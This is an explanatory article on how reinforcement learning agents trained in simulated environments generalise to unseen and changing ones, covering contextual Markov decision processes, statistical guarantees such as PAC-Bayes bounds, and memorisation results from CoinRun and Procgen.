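# Generalisation from simulated training environments to unseen ones when the problems keep changing

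## Training environments, unseen environments and changing problems

Generalisation, in machine learning, is the ability of a trained system to perform well on cases that did not occur in its training. For systems that act, such as robots, game-playing programs and software that operates websites, each case is a whole environment with its own states, rules and rewards. Developers usually train such systems in simulation, because current methods learn through extensive trial and error, and many of the errors would be expensive or dangerous in reality. A simulator supplies a finite number of environments, but the system must then work in others, where the kinds of problem may change from one year to the next. Success in the simulator is evidence about those later problems only if something connects the two. The usual assumption is that the training environments and the future ones come from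 the same probability distribution.

### A robot and its warehouses

A company might train a delivery robot in simulated warehouses. At each moment the robot, called the agent, receives an observation (camera images, wheel speeds, the address on the parcel it carries) and chooses an action, such as turning left or slowing down. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose, usually a neural network. After each action the simulator computes a new situation and a number called the reward, which might be +10 for a parcel on the right shelf, −1 for each minute and −50 for a collision. An episode is one run from start to finish, here a single shift, and the return is the sum of its rewards. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that adjust the policy over thousands or millions of episodes to increase the return.

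Each warehouse counts as one environment, with its own floor plan, aisle width, lighting and floor friction. The company writes an environment generator, a program that produces such warehouses, and runs it 200 times. The company trains the robot in these 200 warehouses, then ships it to a customer whose building is not among them.

The standard formalism for this is the contextual Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a single environment by its states, its actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function and a distribution over starting states. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) extends this to a family of environments by adding a context *c*, which is the seed, identifier or list of parameters that determines which environment the agent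 is in. For the robot, *c* might hold the number of the floor plan, the aisle width and the friction of the floor. The context stays constant within an episode and determines the rewards, the dynamics, the starting states and what the agent can observe. Only the set of available actions is the same across all contexts. A context distribution *p*(*c*) gives the probability of each context, so it serves as the environment distribution.

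A policy π has some average return R(π, *c*) in each environment. Its expected return over the family is the average of these, weighted by how common each environment is:

J(π, *p*) = Σ *p*(*c*) · R(π, *c*)

An integral replaces the sum where the context varies continuously. Suppose that three quarters of warehouses have wide aisles, where the robot earns 100, and one quarter have narrow ones, where it earns 20. Its expected return is 80, which is correct as an average but doesn't reflect how poorly the robot performs in narrow aisles.

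Kirk and colleagues then pick out two subsets of the contexts, one for training and one for testing, and rescale *p*(*c*) within each so that the probabilities again sum to one. The generalisation gap is the difference in expected return:

GenGap(π) = J(π, training set) − J(π, test set)

A robot that scores 80 in its training warehouses and 65 in the test warehouses has a gap of 15. Kirk and colleagues are rightly wary of this measure, because a robot that moves at random will do equally badly everywhere and have a gap of zero. The test environments may also be easier than the training ones, which shrinks the gap without any better learning. They recommend test performance as the main measure and the gap as a supplement, useful when a buyer cares more about predictable performance than about the highest average. Even then, a small gap is evidence only about environments like those in the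 test set.

### How the test relates to the training

The simplest approach is to test an agent in the environment where it trained, and for decades reinforcement learning researchers did little else. By contrast, researchers in supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples, had long kept separate data for testing. In *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues pointed out that a designer with free access to the simulator can keep tuning an algorithm until nothing about the environment is uncertain. In the extreme, the algorithm can contain the best policy from the start and beat every competitor that actually learns. They proposed drawing several environments from a distribution and testing on fresh draws.

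The practice changed slowly. Seven years later, *Gotta Learn Fast* (2018), which presented a benchmark based on the Sonic the Hedgehog video games, still described the field as tending to "train on the test set". The same year, *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a game made for measuring performance on new levels. *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues, 2019) found that the old practice inflated scores and also led researchers who compared algorithms by training return to choose the wrong ones for new conditions.

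In the arrangement that replaced it, training and test environments are separate draws from one unchanging distribution. Statisticians call such draws independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. The company runs its generator 200 times for training, then runs it again with the same settings to produce new floor plans for the test. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced the Procgen suite of generated game levels, uses this arrangement.

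The test environments may also come from a different distribution. Sometimes only the proportions differ, as when narrow aisles were rare in training but are common among customers. In other cases the support differs, so the test includes environments that had zero probability in training, such as a warehouse with ramps when every simulated floor was flat. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) studies a severe form of the problem, in which the agent trains in a single context and must cope with others. An in-between case is a new combination of familiar features, which can't be seen from a list of parameter ranges. If every narrow-aisled warehouse in training had light parcels and every wide-aisled one had heavy parcels, then narrow aisles with heavy parcels are new to the robot, although it has met both features. Kirk and colleagues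 call this combinatorial interpolation and distinguish it from extrapolation, where the test goes further outside what the training covered.

In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) tested how well learning algorithms generalise to unseen environments, using three versions of six simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. The first version kept physical parameters at their default values. The second drew them at random, at every reset, from a range around the defaults. The third drew them from more extreme ranges on either side, to represent unusual cases that a deployed system must handle but could not be trained on. Two ordinary algorithms, when trained on varied environments, coped fairly well with new environments of similar variation, but the extreme versions were harder. Surprisingly, these algorithms generalised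 better overall than schemes that other researchers had designed to improve generalisation.

Those were small networks on small tasks, and methods have changed since, but Biedenkapp (2026) still writes in the position paper *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* that learned policies often fail beyond their training distribution.

The distributions so far have been fixed. In the remaining arrangement, the distribution changes over time, which makes the stream of problems nonstationary. A robot that works in a different warehouse every day meets a new problem every day, but if each warehouse is a fresh draw from the same *p*(*c*), the stream is still stationary. It becomes nonstationary when the distribution itself changes, for example because customers start to build narrower aisles or a new kind of shelving appears that no earlier warehouse had. *In-Context Reinforcement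 Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, lists both the mixture weights and the support of the task distribution among the things that can change.

How much damage a change does also depends on its pace and on whether the drift is virtual or real. Work on continual reinforcement learning, in which an agent must keep learning as its problems change, has typically modelled change as abrupt switches between separate tasks. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) instead varies a hidden parameter of the dynamics gradually, sometimes returning it to earlier values. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) illustrates virtual and real drift with a robot that earns +10 for touching a certain object. Under virtual drift, a different object appears that the robot should leave alone, so what it learned remains true but no longer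 covers every case. Under real drift, touching the original object begins to bring a punishment, so the trained response is now wrong even though everything looks the same.

The contextual Markov decision process does not represent all of this well, because its context stays fixed for a whole episode. Biedenkapp regards this as a poor match for reality. His examples are a robot that steps off a paved path onto grass to let a pedestrian pass, and a battery that runs down as the robot works. Such changes within an episode call for a richer description of the environment. A change in *p*(*c*) between episodes instead alters which environments the agent will meet. According to *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of statistical challenges, researchers who study nonstationarity generally design their algorithms under a specific assumption about how the environment may change.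 Economists speak of Knightian uncertainty when nobody can attach well-founded probabilities to what comes next.

### Performance on arrival and after it

A test in a new environment can measure either zero-shot performance, which is what the agent achieves with no further training there, or adaptation, which is what it achieves after learning from that environment. A robot that works properly on its first morning in an unfamiliar warehouse has generalised zero-shot. If engineers first spend a week retraining it on data from that warehouse, it has adapted.

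The line between them is harder to draw when a policy has memory. Kirk and colleagues let the policy use the whole history of the current episode. If the robot skids once and then brakes earlier for the rest of the shift, this still counts as zero-shot, provided the robot had no extra training in that building and the adjustment came from the policy it arrived with.

Memory of this kind can matter a great deal, as a small example from Biedenkapp shows. There are two contexts and two actions, each numbered 0 and 1, and the reward is 1 only if the action differs from the context. If the contexts are equally common, an agent that cannot observe the context earns one half on average with its first choice, however long it has trained. But if the same context persists for several attempts and the agent can observe its rewards, it can work out the right action after one attempt. Several recent systems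 use the same idea at scale. The policy in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (2025), a paper on racing vehicles that were absent from training, must infer its context at test time from sources such as its interaction history. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) also has the agent infer the context from past interaction, without retraining.

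Kirk and colleagues give practical reasons why zero-shot performance matters even where a system can learn later. A system that will improve on the job must already be reasonably good when it starts, or it is unsafe to deploy. And where auditors must verify a policy before it is used, they may have to repeat the work after each update. Kirk and colleagues concede that some learning on site will probably be possible in most real deployments. How much it helps depends on how quickly the system can retrain compared with how quickly the problem changes. If a warehouse's layout changes every week and retraining takes two weeks, the robot's training will always be out of date.

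### Two steps from the simulator to the future

The company that tests its robot on freshly generated warehouses, and then promises good performance to customers, has made two inferences. It has reasoned from a finite set of environments to the distribution behind them, and from that distribution to the problems its customers will bring. Write *p* for the distribution behind the generator and *q* for the distribution of future problems, supposing for now that there is one. The total shortfall is then the sum of two parts:

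J(π, training set) − J(π, *q*) = [J(π, training set) − J(π, *p*)] + [J(π, *p*) − J(π, *q*)]

This identity just subtracts J(π, *p*) and adds it back, but it separates two failures that look the same to a customer.

The step from sample to distribution can fail even when *p* and *q* are identical. Suppose the generator describes customers' warehouses perfectly but the company runs it only ten times. The robot may memorise those ten floor plans, earning 80 in training and 50 in any other warehouse. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states formally that, even when the training contexts come from the test distribution, too few of them typically produce an overfitted policy, one that suits its training environments far better than new ones.

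An agent can generalise from its training environments to the distribution they came from and still fail in the environments it meets later. Suppose the company now runs the generator a million times, and the robot earns 80 in training and 79 in fresh simulated warehouses. But the programmers gave every floor good grip, and customers' floors are slippery after mopping, so the robot earns 40 in the real buildings. In 2011, Whiteson and colleagues called this uncertainty overfitting, meaning that an agent suits the distribution the evaluators chose but does badly in the one they meant to represent. Their example was a helicopter that must hover in unknown wind, when the people who write the simulator have only limited information about typical wind. Zhao and colleagues likewise distinguish the question of whether an agent copes with new draws from a correctly modelled distribution from the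 problem that nobody can model the unconstrained real world correctly.

The two parts can also offset each other. If a robot has memorised its training warehouses but its customers' buildings happen to be easy, the total shortfall may be near zero, though only by a coincidence that will not last.

The second bracket covers more than one problem. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) lists the gap between simulation and reality separately from test domains that change over time. With a simulation gap, *q* differs from *p* on the day of delivery. When the domain changes over time, *q* may match *p* on that day and diverge later, so *q* needs a date, and a promise that was sound in January can be false by June. A held-out test from the company's own generator cannot reveal either problem, because every warehouse in it comes from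 *p*. The test estimates only the first bracket, and the company needs information from outside the generator to estimate the second.

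## What a finite sample of environments can guarantee if the distribution stays fixed

Suppose the company's generator describes its customers' buildings perfectly, and the mix of buildings never changes. Then *p* and *q* are the same distribution, the second bracket is zero, and the company only has to generalise from a sample to the distribution it came from. Statistical theory bounds the error in that step. How tight the bound is depends mostly on whether the company tests a finished policy in new environments or wants a guarantee from the same environments it used for training.

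### Testing a finished policy in fresh environments

The company freezes the policy, generates *N* new warehouses and runs the robot once in each, counting every run as a success or a failure. Let *f* be the true failure rate, meaning the probability that the robot fails in a warehouse drawn from *p*. The robot succeeds in one warehouse with probability 1 − *f*. Because the draws are independent, it succeeds in all of them with probability (1 − *f*)^*N*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *f* at which a perfect record would have a probability of only 5%:

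*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*N*) ≈ 3/*N*

A robot with no failures in 1,000 fresh warehouses therefore has a failure rate of at most about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. After 50 warehouses without a failure, the bound is about 6%, which is too weak to reassure a customer with heavy shelving. To certify a rate of at most 1 in 10,000, the company needs to test the robot in about 30,000 warehouses without a failure. A single failure in 1,000 warehouses raises the bound from 0.3% to nearly 0.5%.

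This calculation does not depend on the size of the neural network or the variety of the warehouses. The company does not need to know whether the distribution contains 200 floor plans or infinitely many. It only has to fix the policy before the test and draw the warehouses independently from *p*. Testing on 30,000 simulated warehouses may take a few days of computing, but almost no company could run the same test in real buildings.

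*N* is the number of environments, and running the robot for longer in each one doesn't increase it. Suppose the company generates ten warehouses and runs 100 shifts in each, all without failure. If failures depend on the floor plan, the 100 shifts in one building succeed or fail together, and the company has ten independent results rather than 1,000. The bound is then about 26%, not 0.3%. In less extreme cases some of the variation lies between warehouses and some between shifts in the same warehouse. With *m* shifts in each of *N* warehouses, the variance of the measured average is

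σ²(between warehouses)/*N* + σ²(between shifts)/(*N*·*m*)

More shifts shrink only the second term. However large *m* becomes, the uncertainty about new warehouses falls only as *N* grows.

Single time steps are even less independent than shifts. Sun, Bilaloglu and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning*, point out that a robot collects data in sequence, and each movement limits where it can be next and what it can observe. They review methods that steer a robot so that the time it spends in each region matches a chosen distribution, which reduces these correlations. This makes the data from one warehouse more informative about that warehouse, but even with perfect coverage, the warehouse is still a single draw from the distribution of warehouses.

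The training environments can't replace fresh ones as a test either, because the company chose the policy for its success in them. If each of 1,000 policies fails in its own random half of all warehouses, a given policy passes ten training warehouses with probability 1 in 1,024. The chance that at least one of the thousand passes all ten is about 62%, and a training procedure that searches for the best record will then select one that does. If the company treated those ten warehouses as a test, it would report a failure rate of at most 26% for a policy that fails half the time. The same bias builds up more slowly when engineers look at the test results, adjust the robot and test again in the same warehouses.

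### A guarantee from the training environments themselves

A laboratory that has scanned 200 real buildings at considerable cost will want to train on all of them, leaving none for a test. It can still obtain a guarantee if it corrects for the search among policies, using the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. "Approximately" refers to a margin of error, and "probably" to a small chance that the sample was unrepresentative and the guarantee is wrong.

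Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, carried a bound of this kind over from supervised learning to robots. They let a whole environment take the place of one labelled example, and the robot's complete run through it take the place of one prediction. The policy's cost in an environment must lie between 0 and 1, and in most of their experiments it is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Their theorem then states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training environments,

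C_D(P) ≤ C_S(P) + √[ (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N) ]

Here D is the environment distribution and S is the set of *N* training environments. P is a probability distribution over policies, from which the robot draws its policy at random, with better policies more likely. The simulator can compute C_S(P), the average cost in the training environments, but nobody can directly observe C_D(P), the expected cost in a new environment.

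Everything under the square root corrects for having trained and measured on the same sample. The prior, P₀, is a distribution over policies that the designers fix before they look at any training environment. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P‖P₀) measures how far training has moved P from the prior. It is the average, over policies drawn from P, of the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed each policy's probability. If training changes nothing, the divergence is zero. If the designers start with 50 equally likely policies and training settles on one, it is ln 50, or about 3.9. A large neural network fitted closely to its training environments can have a divergence in the thousands, and the bound is then useless unless *N* is in the thousands too. The bound holds whatever prior the designers choose, but a bad prior makes it looser because training has to move P further.

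The term ln(2√N/δ) grows slowly as the required confidence rises. For 1,000 environments and δ = 0.01 it is about 8.8, and lowering δ by a factor of 100 adds only 4.6. The denominator matters more, because the whole correction shrinks roughly as 1/√N. With 1,000 environments, 50 candidate policies and δ = 0.01, the correction is at most about 0.08, so a robot that collided in 8% of its training environments would be guaranteed a collision rate of at most 16%.

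Majumdar and colleagues use this form for training, but they report their final guarantees from a tighter version of the theorem, which gains most when failures are rare. When a policy has no training failures at all, the tighter version reduces to

C_D(P) ≤ 1 − exp(−[KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)]/N)

The formula for a fresh test is the same, except that ln(1/δ) replaces the square bracket. At 95% confidence, a perfect record in 1,000 fresh environments bounds the failure rate at 0.3%, while a perfect record in 1,000 training environments bounds it at about 1.1% for one policy picked from 50. Reusing the training environments therefore makes the bound nearly four times as high in this case, and much higher still when there are more policies to choose from.

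### What the guarantees came to in practice

In the simplest experiment, Majumdar and colleagues simulated a small wheeled vehicle that had to drive through a ten-by-ten-metre space for five seconds without hitting any of the 20 to 40 cylinders placed there at random. A simple rule steered it away from nearby obstacles, and they used training to choose among 50 settings of that rule. To check the guarantees, which hold with 99% confidence, they ran the resulting policies in 100,000 further environments.

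| Training environments | Guaranteed success rate | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| 500 | 86.5% | 91.6% |
| 1,000 | 87.9% | 91.2% |
| 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% |

The vehicle performed little better after training on 10,000 environments than on 100. With so few policies to choose from, 100 environments were enough to find a good one, and the other 9,900 only brought the guarantee closer to the vehicle's true performance. When Majumdar and colleagues let training vary ten numbers in the steering rule freely, 100 environments gave slightly better measured performance (92.5%) but a weaker guarantee (77.6%), as expected from a wider search.

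In the harder task, grasping, a simulated robot arm trained on 2,000 objects picked at random from a database of more than 50,000. A neural network chose where to grip each object from a depth image. The guaranteed success rate on new objects was 70.6%, and the measured rate on 1,000 new objects was 82.0%. An identical network trained without the correction term in its objective reached 78.0%, so the correction helped with training as well as certification.

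The test on those 1,000 new objects also provides a guarantee. With 820 successes in 1,000 independent trials, the true success rate is at least about 79% at 99% confidence, well above the 70.6% from PAC-Bayes. A separate test therefore gives a better guarantee when fresh environments are easy to generate, as with a fast simulator. The PAC-Bayes bound is more useful when environments are scarce.

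Majumdar and colleagues also trained a policy in 1,000 simulated environments for a light drone, which had to fly among large cylinders for five seconds and land safely. The guaranteed success rate was 88.6%. The real drone, in a netted area of 7 by 18 metres, succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. This agrees with the guarantee but is weak evidence for it, since a drone with a true success rate of only 80% would do at least as well about one time in five. The theorem covers only further simulated environments, so it extends to the netted area only if the simulator matched the drone's real behaviour. The researchers had fitted the simulator to measurements of the drone, and a motion-capture system supplied the readings of a simulated depth sensor, so the match was probably closer than it would be for most deployed robots.

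The theorem assumes that environments are drawn from an underlying distribution (Assumption 1 in the paper). Majumdar and colleagues think it unrealistic to specify a distribution over all the environments a robot might meet, so they require only independent samples from it. This is an advantage over older methods of robust control, which need an explicit description of the uncertainty. But the distribution has to exist, and the robot's future environments have to come from it. Both conditions hold in the simulated experiments because the same program generated the training and test environments. For the delivery company, they are assumptions about its future customers. The company can at least notice when these assumptions are badly wrong. If a robot with a guaranteed success rate of 87.9% fails in 30 of its first 100 buildings, the buildings most likely came from a different distribution,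 because bad luck alone would rarely cause so many failures.

A later method makes the guarantee depend less on the simulator. Agarwal, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning by Combining Generative Models*, used generated environments only to build the prior. For a robot that must pick up mugs, a generator might produce hollow cylinders as crude approximations. The method trains one policy on each of many sets of generated cylinders and gives these policies equal weight. It then shifts the weight towards the policies that do well on a limited collection of real mugs. Only the real mugs count towards *N*, so the guarantee applies to new mugs from the same source even if the cylinders resemble them poorly, although the bound is then looser. In two tasks, grasping mugs and flying a drone among obstacles, the method guaranteed success in 80 to 95%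 of new environments.

### How many environments a learner needs

The bounds so far certify whatever policy training produced, good or bad. A company would also like to know beforehand how many environments it must collect to get a good policy.

Jonathan Baxter gave the problem a general form in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2000). What he called an "environment" is a collection of related tasks with a probability distribution over them, so it corresponds to the environment distribution here. The learner draws several tasks and several examples of each, then uses them to select a set of possible solutions that is narrow enough to make a new task easy to learn but wide enough to contain a good solution to it. Baxter proved that if the learner has seen enough tasks, and enough examples of each, a set that contains good solutions to the training tasks will probably contain good solutions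 to new tasks from the same distribution. When the tasks are suitably related, seeing more of them reduces the number of examples needed for each. But more examples of each task can't make up for too few tasks, for the same reason that extra shifts in ten warehouses can't replace more warehouses.

The corresponding problem for agents is meta reinforcement learning, in which an agent practises on a set of training tasks so that it can solve a new one quickly. In *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks*, Rimon, Tamar and Adler (2022) asked how many training tasks an agent needs to perform nearly as well as the best possible agent that knows the task distribution but not which task it has drawn. In one of their examples, an agent must find a goal hidden somewhere on a semicircle. The best strategy is to search along the semicircle until it finds the goal, then go straight there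 in later attempts.

Their method first estimates the task distribution and then trains on the estimate. It places a small bell-shaped bump of probability over each training task and adds the bumps together, so the agent also practises on tasks that lie between the ones it was given. Under assumptions about the smoothness of the true distribution, the shortfall from the best possible behaviour is, with high probability, at most a constant times

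(ln *n* / *n*)^(α/(2α + *d*))

where *n* is the number of training tasks, α measures smoothness (at best 1) and *d* is the number of parameters that distinguish one task from another. The dimension *d* dominates. On the semicircle a single number fixes the goal, so *d* = 1, and halving the bound takes somewhat more than eight times as many tasks. With ten parameters it takes more than 4,000 times as many. If the designers know nothing about the structure and treat every transition probability as a separate parameter, a toy world of ten states, two actions and two possible costs already has 240 of them.

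Rimon and colleagues argue that practical task distributions often have far fewer dimensions than their descriptions suggest, and they extend the analysis to use this. The number of environments a learner needs therefore depends more on how many independent ways they differ than on how complicated each one looks. If floor plan, aisle width, friction, lighting and traffic all vary separately, 200 warehouses cover the combinations very thinly. An earlier bound for the same problem grew with the number of states raised to the power of the length of the agent's history, which would require an impractical number of environments even for the semicircle. Adding the bumps to an existing algorithm also improved its performance on unseen tasks.

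This is compatible with the PAC-Bayes result that 1,000 environments are enough for a useful guarantee, because a guarantee doesn't require a good policy. Testing a robot in a thousand fresh warehouses can show quite precisely that it fails 40% of the time. Rimon and colleagues compare a policy with the best that any agent could do, which requires much more knowledge of the distribution.

### Rare disasters behind a good average

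All these guarantees concern averages over the distribution, and an average can be excellent even when rare failures are catastrophic. Suppose that in 1 warehouse in 100,000 a reflective wall confuses the robot's camera and it drives into a group of people. A test in 1,000 fresh warehouses has a 99% chance of including no such wall, in which case the results will look the same as those of a robot without the fault. Reliably detecting the fault would require testing in about 300,000 warehouses.

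The bound's usefulness also depends on how the company measures cost. If every failure counts as 1, a scratched parcel counts as much as a fatal accident. The company could instead weight failures by their damage, but the theorem requires costs between 0 and 1, so the worst possible outcome has to be 1 and every other outcome a fraction of it. If the worst outcome costs £10 million, a margin of error of 0.03, which looks small for a collision rate, becomes £300,000 per warehouse. The bound still holds, but it is too loose to be useful to an insurer.

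Researchers have tried to guarantee safety instead of average performance. *High Confidence Generalization for Reinforcement Learning* (Kostas, Chandak and colleagues, 2021) presents several classes of algorithms that train on an accessible set of environments and carry probabilistic guarantees of safe behaviour in others from the same distribution. Designers can choose among various definitions of safety, but no definition removes the need for data, because a sample in which an event never occurs provides the same evidence about that event however safety is defined. Unless the designers know something else about the robot or its surroundings, the limit of about 3/*N* still applies.

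An average can also hide poor performance in one type of building, as it did with the narrow aisles. A guarantee of 87.9% still allows complete failure in a type that makes up 12% of the market. The company can test that type separately, but it must first recognise it as a type and then collect a new sample of such buildings, large enough to support its own guarantee.

### Similar environments with a shared policy that is hard to find

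In *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021) proved that a learner with unlimited samples from a fixed distribution of environments may still be unable to find a policy that works across it, even when the environments are very similar.

Malik and colleagues describe similarity with a condition called weak proximity, which requires all the environments to share the same states and actions. In any given state, an action must earn nearly the same reward and lead to nearly the same distribution of next states in every environment. They measure the difference between these distributions by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A single policy must also be nearly optimal in every environment when the agent begins from the usual starting state.

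Generalisation is easy when the environments differ very little. By the classical Simulation Lemma, a policy's total reward in two such environments differs by at most *H* times the sum of the largest differences in reward and in transition probabilities, where *H* is the number of steps in an episode. When both differences are much smaller than 1/*H*, the learner can solve one environment and use the solution everywhere. When either is about as large as 1/*H*, Malik and colleagues show that the number of simulator queries a learner needs can grow exponentially with *H*. Each query returns the result of one action in one state. This holds even though the learner can draw unlimited environments and query any state directly, and each environment is easy to solve by itself.

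The proof uses a tree of left and right turns. The first half of the turns leads the agent to one of many branches. In every environment, each branch contains exactly one path that earns the full reward of 1, in small amounts along the way. In almost all branches this path changes from one environment to the next, but in one hidden branch it is the same in every environment.

An agent that trains in one environment can pick any branch, find the rewarded path there and earn the full reward. In other environments that path usually earns nothing, and its average reward is at most 2/*H*. The shared path would earn 1 everywhere, but nothing in a single environment distinguishes it from the others, so the agent has to search the branches, of which there are more than 500 million in a 60-turn episode. Malik and colleagues prove that even when an agent can adapt at test time, training can need exponentially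 many queries to make a new environment substantially quicker to solve than it would be from scratch.

Strong proximity tightens the condition by requiring the shared policy to be nearly optimal from every state, including states it would never reach by itself. The learner can then choose one turn at a time. At each fork, it samples environments, estimates the best total reward still obtainable in each after going left and after going right, and takes the turn with the higher average. In the hard tree, this procedure fails at the first fork because every environment has a path on each side that earns 1, so the averages are equal. Those rewards come from different policies in different environments, and no single policy achieves them all. Under strong proximity, one policy nearly does, so the averages reliably identify the better turn. Malik and colleagues prove that the number of environments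 required then grows with about the square of the episode length instead of exponentially.

They acknowledge that the positive result covers only a toy setting, in which each action has a certain outcome that is the same in all environments. The negative result is a worst case built around a deliberately hidden path, and nobody has shown that warehouses resemble it. Real floor plans offer clues that the tree lacks, such as signs and the width of an aisle. The difficulty also lies entirely in finding the path. If the learner were given it, 1,000 fresh environments without a failure would certify a failure rate of at most 0.3%, as they would for any other policy.

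## What a finite set of training environments leaves undetermined

Two policies can earn the same reward in every training environment and still behave differently in a new one. Suppose three robots have each delivered every parcel correctly in a company's 200 simulated warehouses. One has stored a separate route for each floor plan, another reads the aisle signs, and the third follows a yellow line on the floor that happened to lead to the right shelf in every warehouse. Their training records are identical, so the company can't use them to tell which robot it has.

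The robot with the stored routes would fail a test in newly generated warehouses, because it has no route for a new floor plan. The robot that follows the line would pass, because the generator puts the same line in new warehouses too. Even the robot that reads signs may run into trouble if it misreads an unfamiliar style of sign and has never had a reason to learn to check its reading.

### Memorised levels

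The clearest measurements of memorisation come from CoinRun, a game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. Each level counts as one environment. A character starts at the far left, and a single coin lies at the far right, with obstacles in between, some of which move. Touching an obstacle ends the level, and only the coin gives reward. A number called a seed determines the whole level, so researchers can generate as many levels as they like and know exactly how many an agent has trained on.

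The researchers trained nine agents for 256 million steps each. Eight practised on fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, while the ninth got a new level in every episode and met about two million of them. All nine then played new levels from the same generator without further training. The researchers repeated the whole experiment five times with different training sets. The average results for the better of their two main neural networks, called IMPALA, were:

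| Training levels | Training levels solved | New levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| New level every episode | 98.1% | 98.3% |

The agent with 100 levels played each of them roughly 20,000 times, enough to learn what to do at every point of every level. It must also have learned some general skill, because it solved two thirds of the new levels. But its training score was slightly higher than that of the agent with 16,000 levels, so choosing between them by training score would have meant picking the one that did worse on new levels.

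The number of levels an agent needs depends on the game. In a simple maze game from the same study, where the agent sees only the cells near it, training on 1,000 mazes left a gap of 24 percentage points. The gap was 12 points with 16,000 mazes and about one point with 64,000. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* extended the measurement to the 16 games of the Procgen suite, using training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and 200 million training steps on each. Agents strongly overfitted the small sets in almost every game and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap.

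The Procgen researchers also found that, in many of the games, training performance rose once the training set passed a certain size. In supervised learning it usually falls, because a larger set is harder to fit. They attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum: levels vary in difficulty, and an agent that learns a general skill on some of them can use it to get further in others. The same rise had appeared in the CoinRun study, in a harder version of the game with several coins per level. The average training score was 14.0 with 100 levels, 10.4 with 1,600 and 15.2 with about 410,000, while the score on new levels rose steadily from 2.2 to 8.9 to 15.2. The 1,600 levels may have been too many to memorise but too few to teach the general skill properly.

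Another Procgen experiment replaced the variety of levels with a fixed sequence. The agent always began on the same first level, moved on to the same second level if it succeeded, and started again from the beginning if it failed. Researchers had long trained agents on Atari games in a similar way. In most of the games, the agents became competent at the first several levels, and their training curves looked like steady progress. Shuffling the levels showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about each game in general.

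Larger networks and standard remedies from supervised learning both narrow the gap. In the CoinRun study, agents trained on 500 levels did better on new ones when the researchers penalised large network weights or covered random patches of the image. Combining such remedies added little, which suggests that they address the same cause. Randomness in the agent's actions during training helped more than any of these remedies.

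It's less clear how much of the gap later work has removed, partly because a gap is hard to interpret by itself. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, compared trained agents with a policy that presses buttons at random in the same levels. Each agent trained on 200 levels, mostly for only 8 million steps. In five of eight games, the agents did clearly better than random play on new levels. In Heist they did not. Longer runs of 25 million steps raised the Heist training score by more than half but barely changed the score on new levels. After these runs, the agents solved about 69% of their training levels and 30% of the new ones, while random play solved about 32% of the new ones.

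This is a preprint by one independent researcher with a small computing budget. The longer runs also used more parallel copies of the game, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training time. The results do show that memorisation remains easy to produce with a standard algorithm and 200 levels. Keshari also cites newer methods with better reported results on Procgen, including one that combines larger networks with a modified algorithm and one that takes exploratory actions at test time.

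A policy network outputs a probability for each action, and a tester can either sample an action from those probabilities or always take the most probable one. In the same study, agents playing new levels of the game Miner scored 5.93 when their actions were sampled, against 1.17 for random play. The same networks scored only 0.60 when they always took the most probable action. Keshari suggests, without having isolated the cause, that an agent which always takes the most probable action can repeat a failing move indefinitely, whereas even random play would eventually get past the obstacle.

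### Uncertainty about an environment in plain view

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, explain how such stubbornness can be the best policy in training and a bad one afterwards. In their first experiment, the agent sees an image from a standard collection of clothing images and must name the type of clothing. A correct guess ends the episode without a penalty. If the agent guesses wrong, it loses one point and must guess again about the same image.

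The image fully determines the correct label. On the training images, the best policy is to name that label at once, and the agent can learn to do this perfectly. It will sometimes mislabel a new image, and because the image stays the same after a wrong guess, a policy that depends only on the image repeats the mistake at every later step. Ghosh and colleagues observed this behaviour with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They also tested a version that guessed at random after its first mistake and another that tried labels from most to least likely. Both did better on new images, although all three versions performed equally well in training.

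Suppose that, after training, the agent assigns a 60% chance that a new image shows a coat, 30% that it shows a pullover and 10% that it shows a shirt. Each episode ends after at most ten guesses.

- An agent that always answers "coat" loses all ten points in 40% of cases, an average loss of 4.
- An agent that works through the labels in order loses one point if the answer is "pullover" and two if it is "shirt", an average of 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5.
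- An agent with no memory can't rule out labels it has already tried, so it does best to guess at random. Ghosh and colleagues derive that it should choose each label with probability proportional to the square root of that label's chance of being correct. Here that gives about 47%, 33% and 19%, and an average loss of about 1.6.

In training, where the agent knows every label for certain, all of these rules lose nothing.

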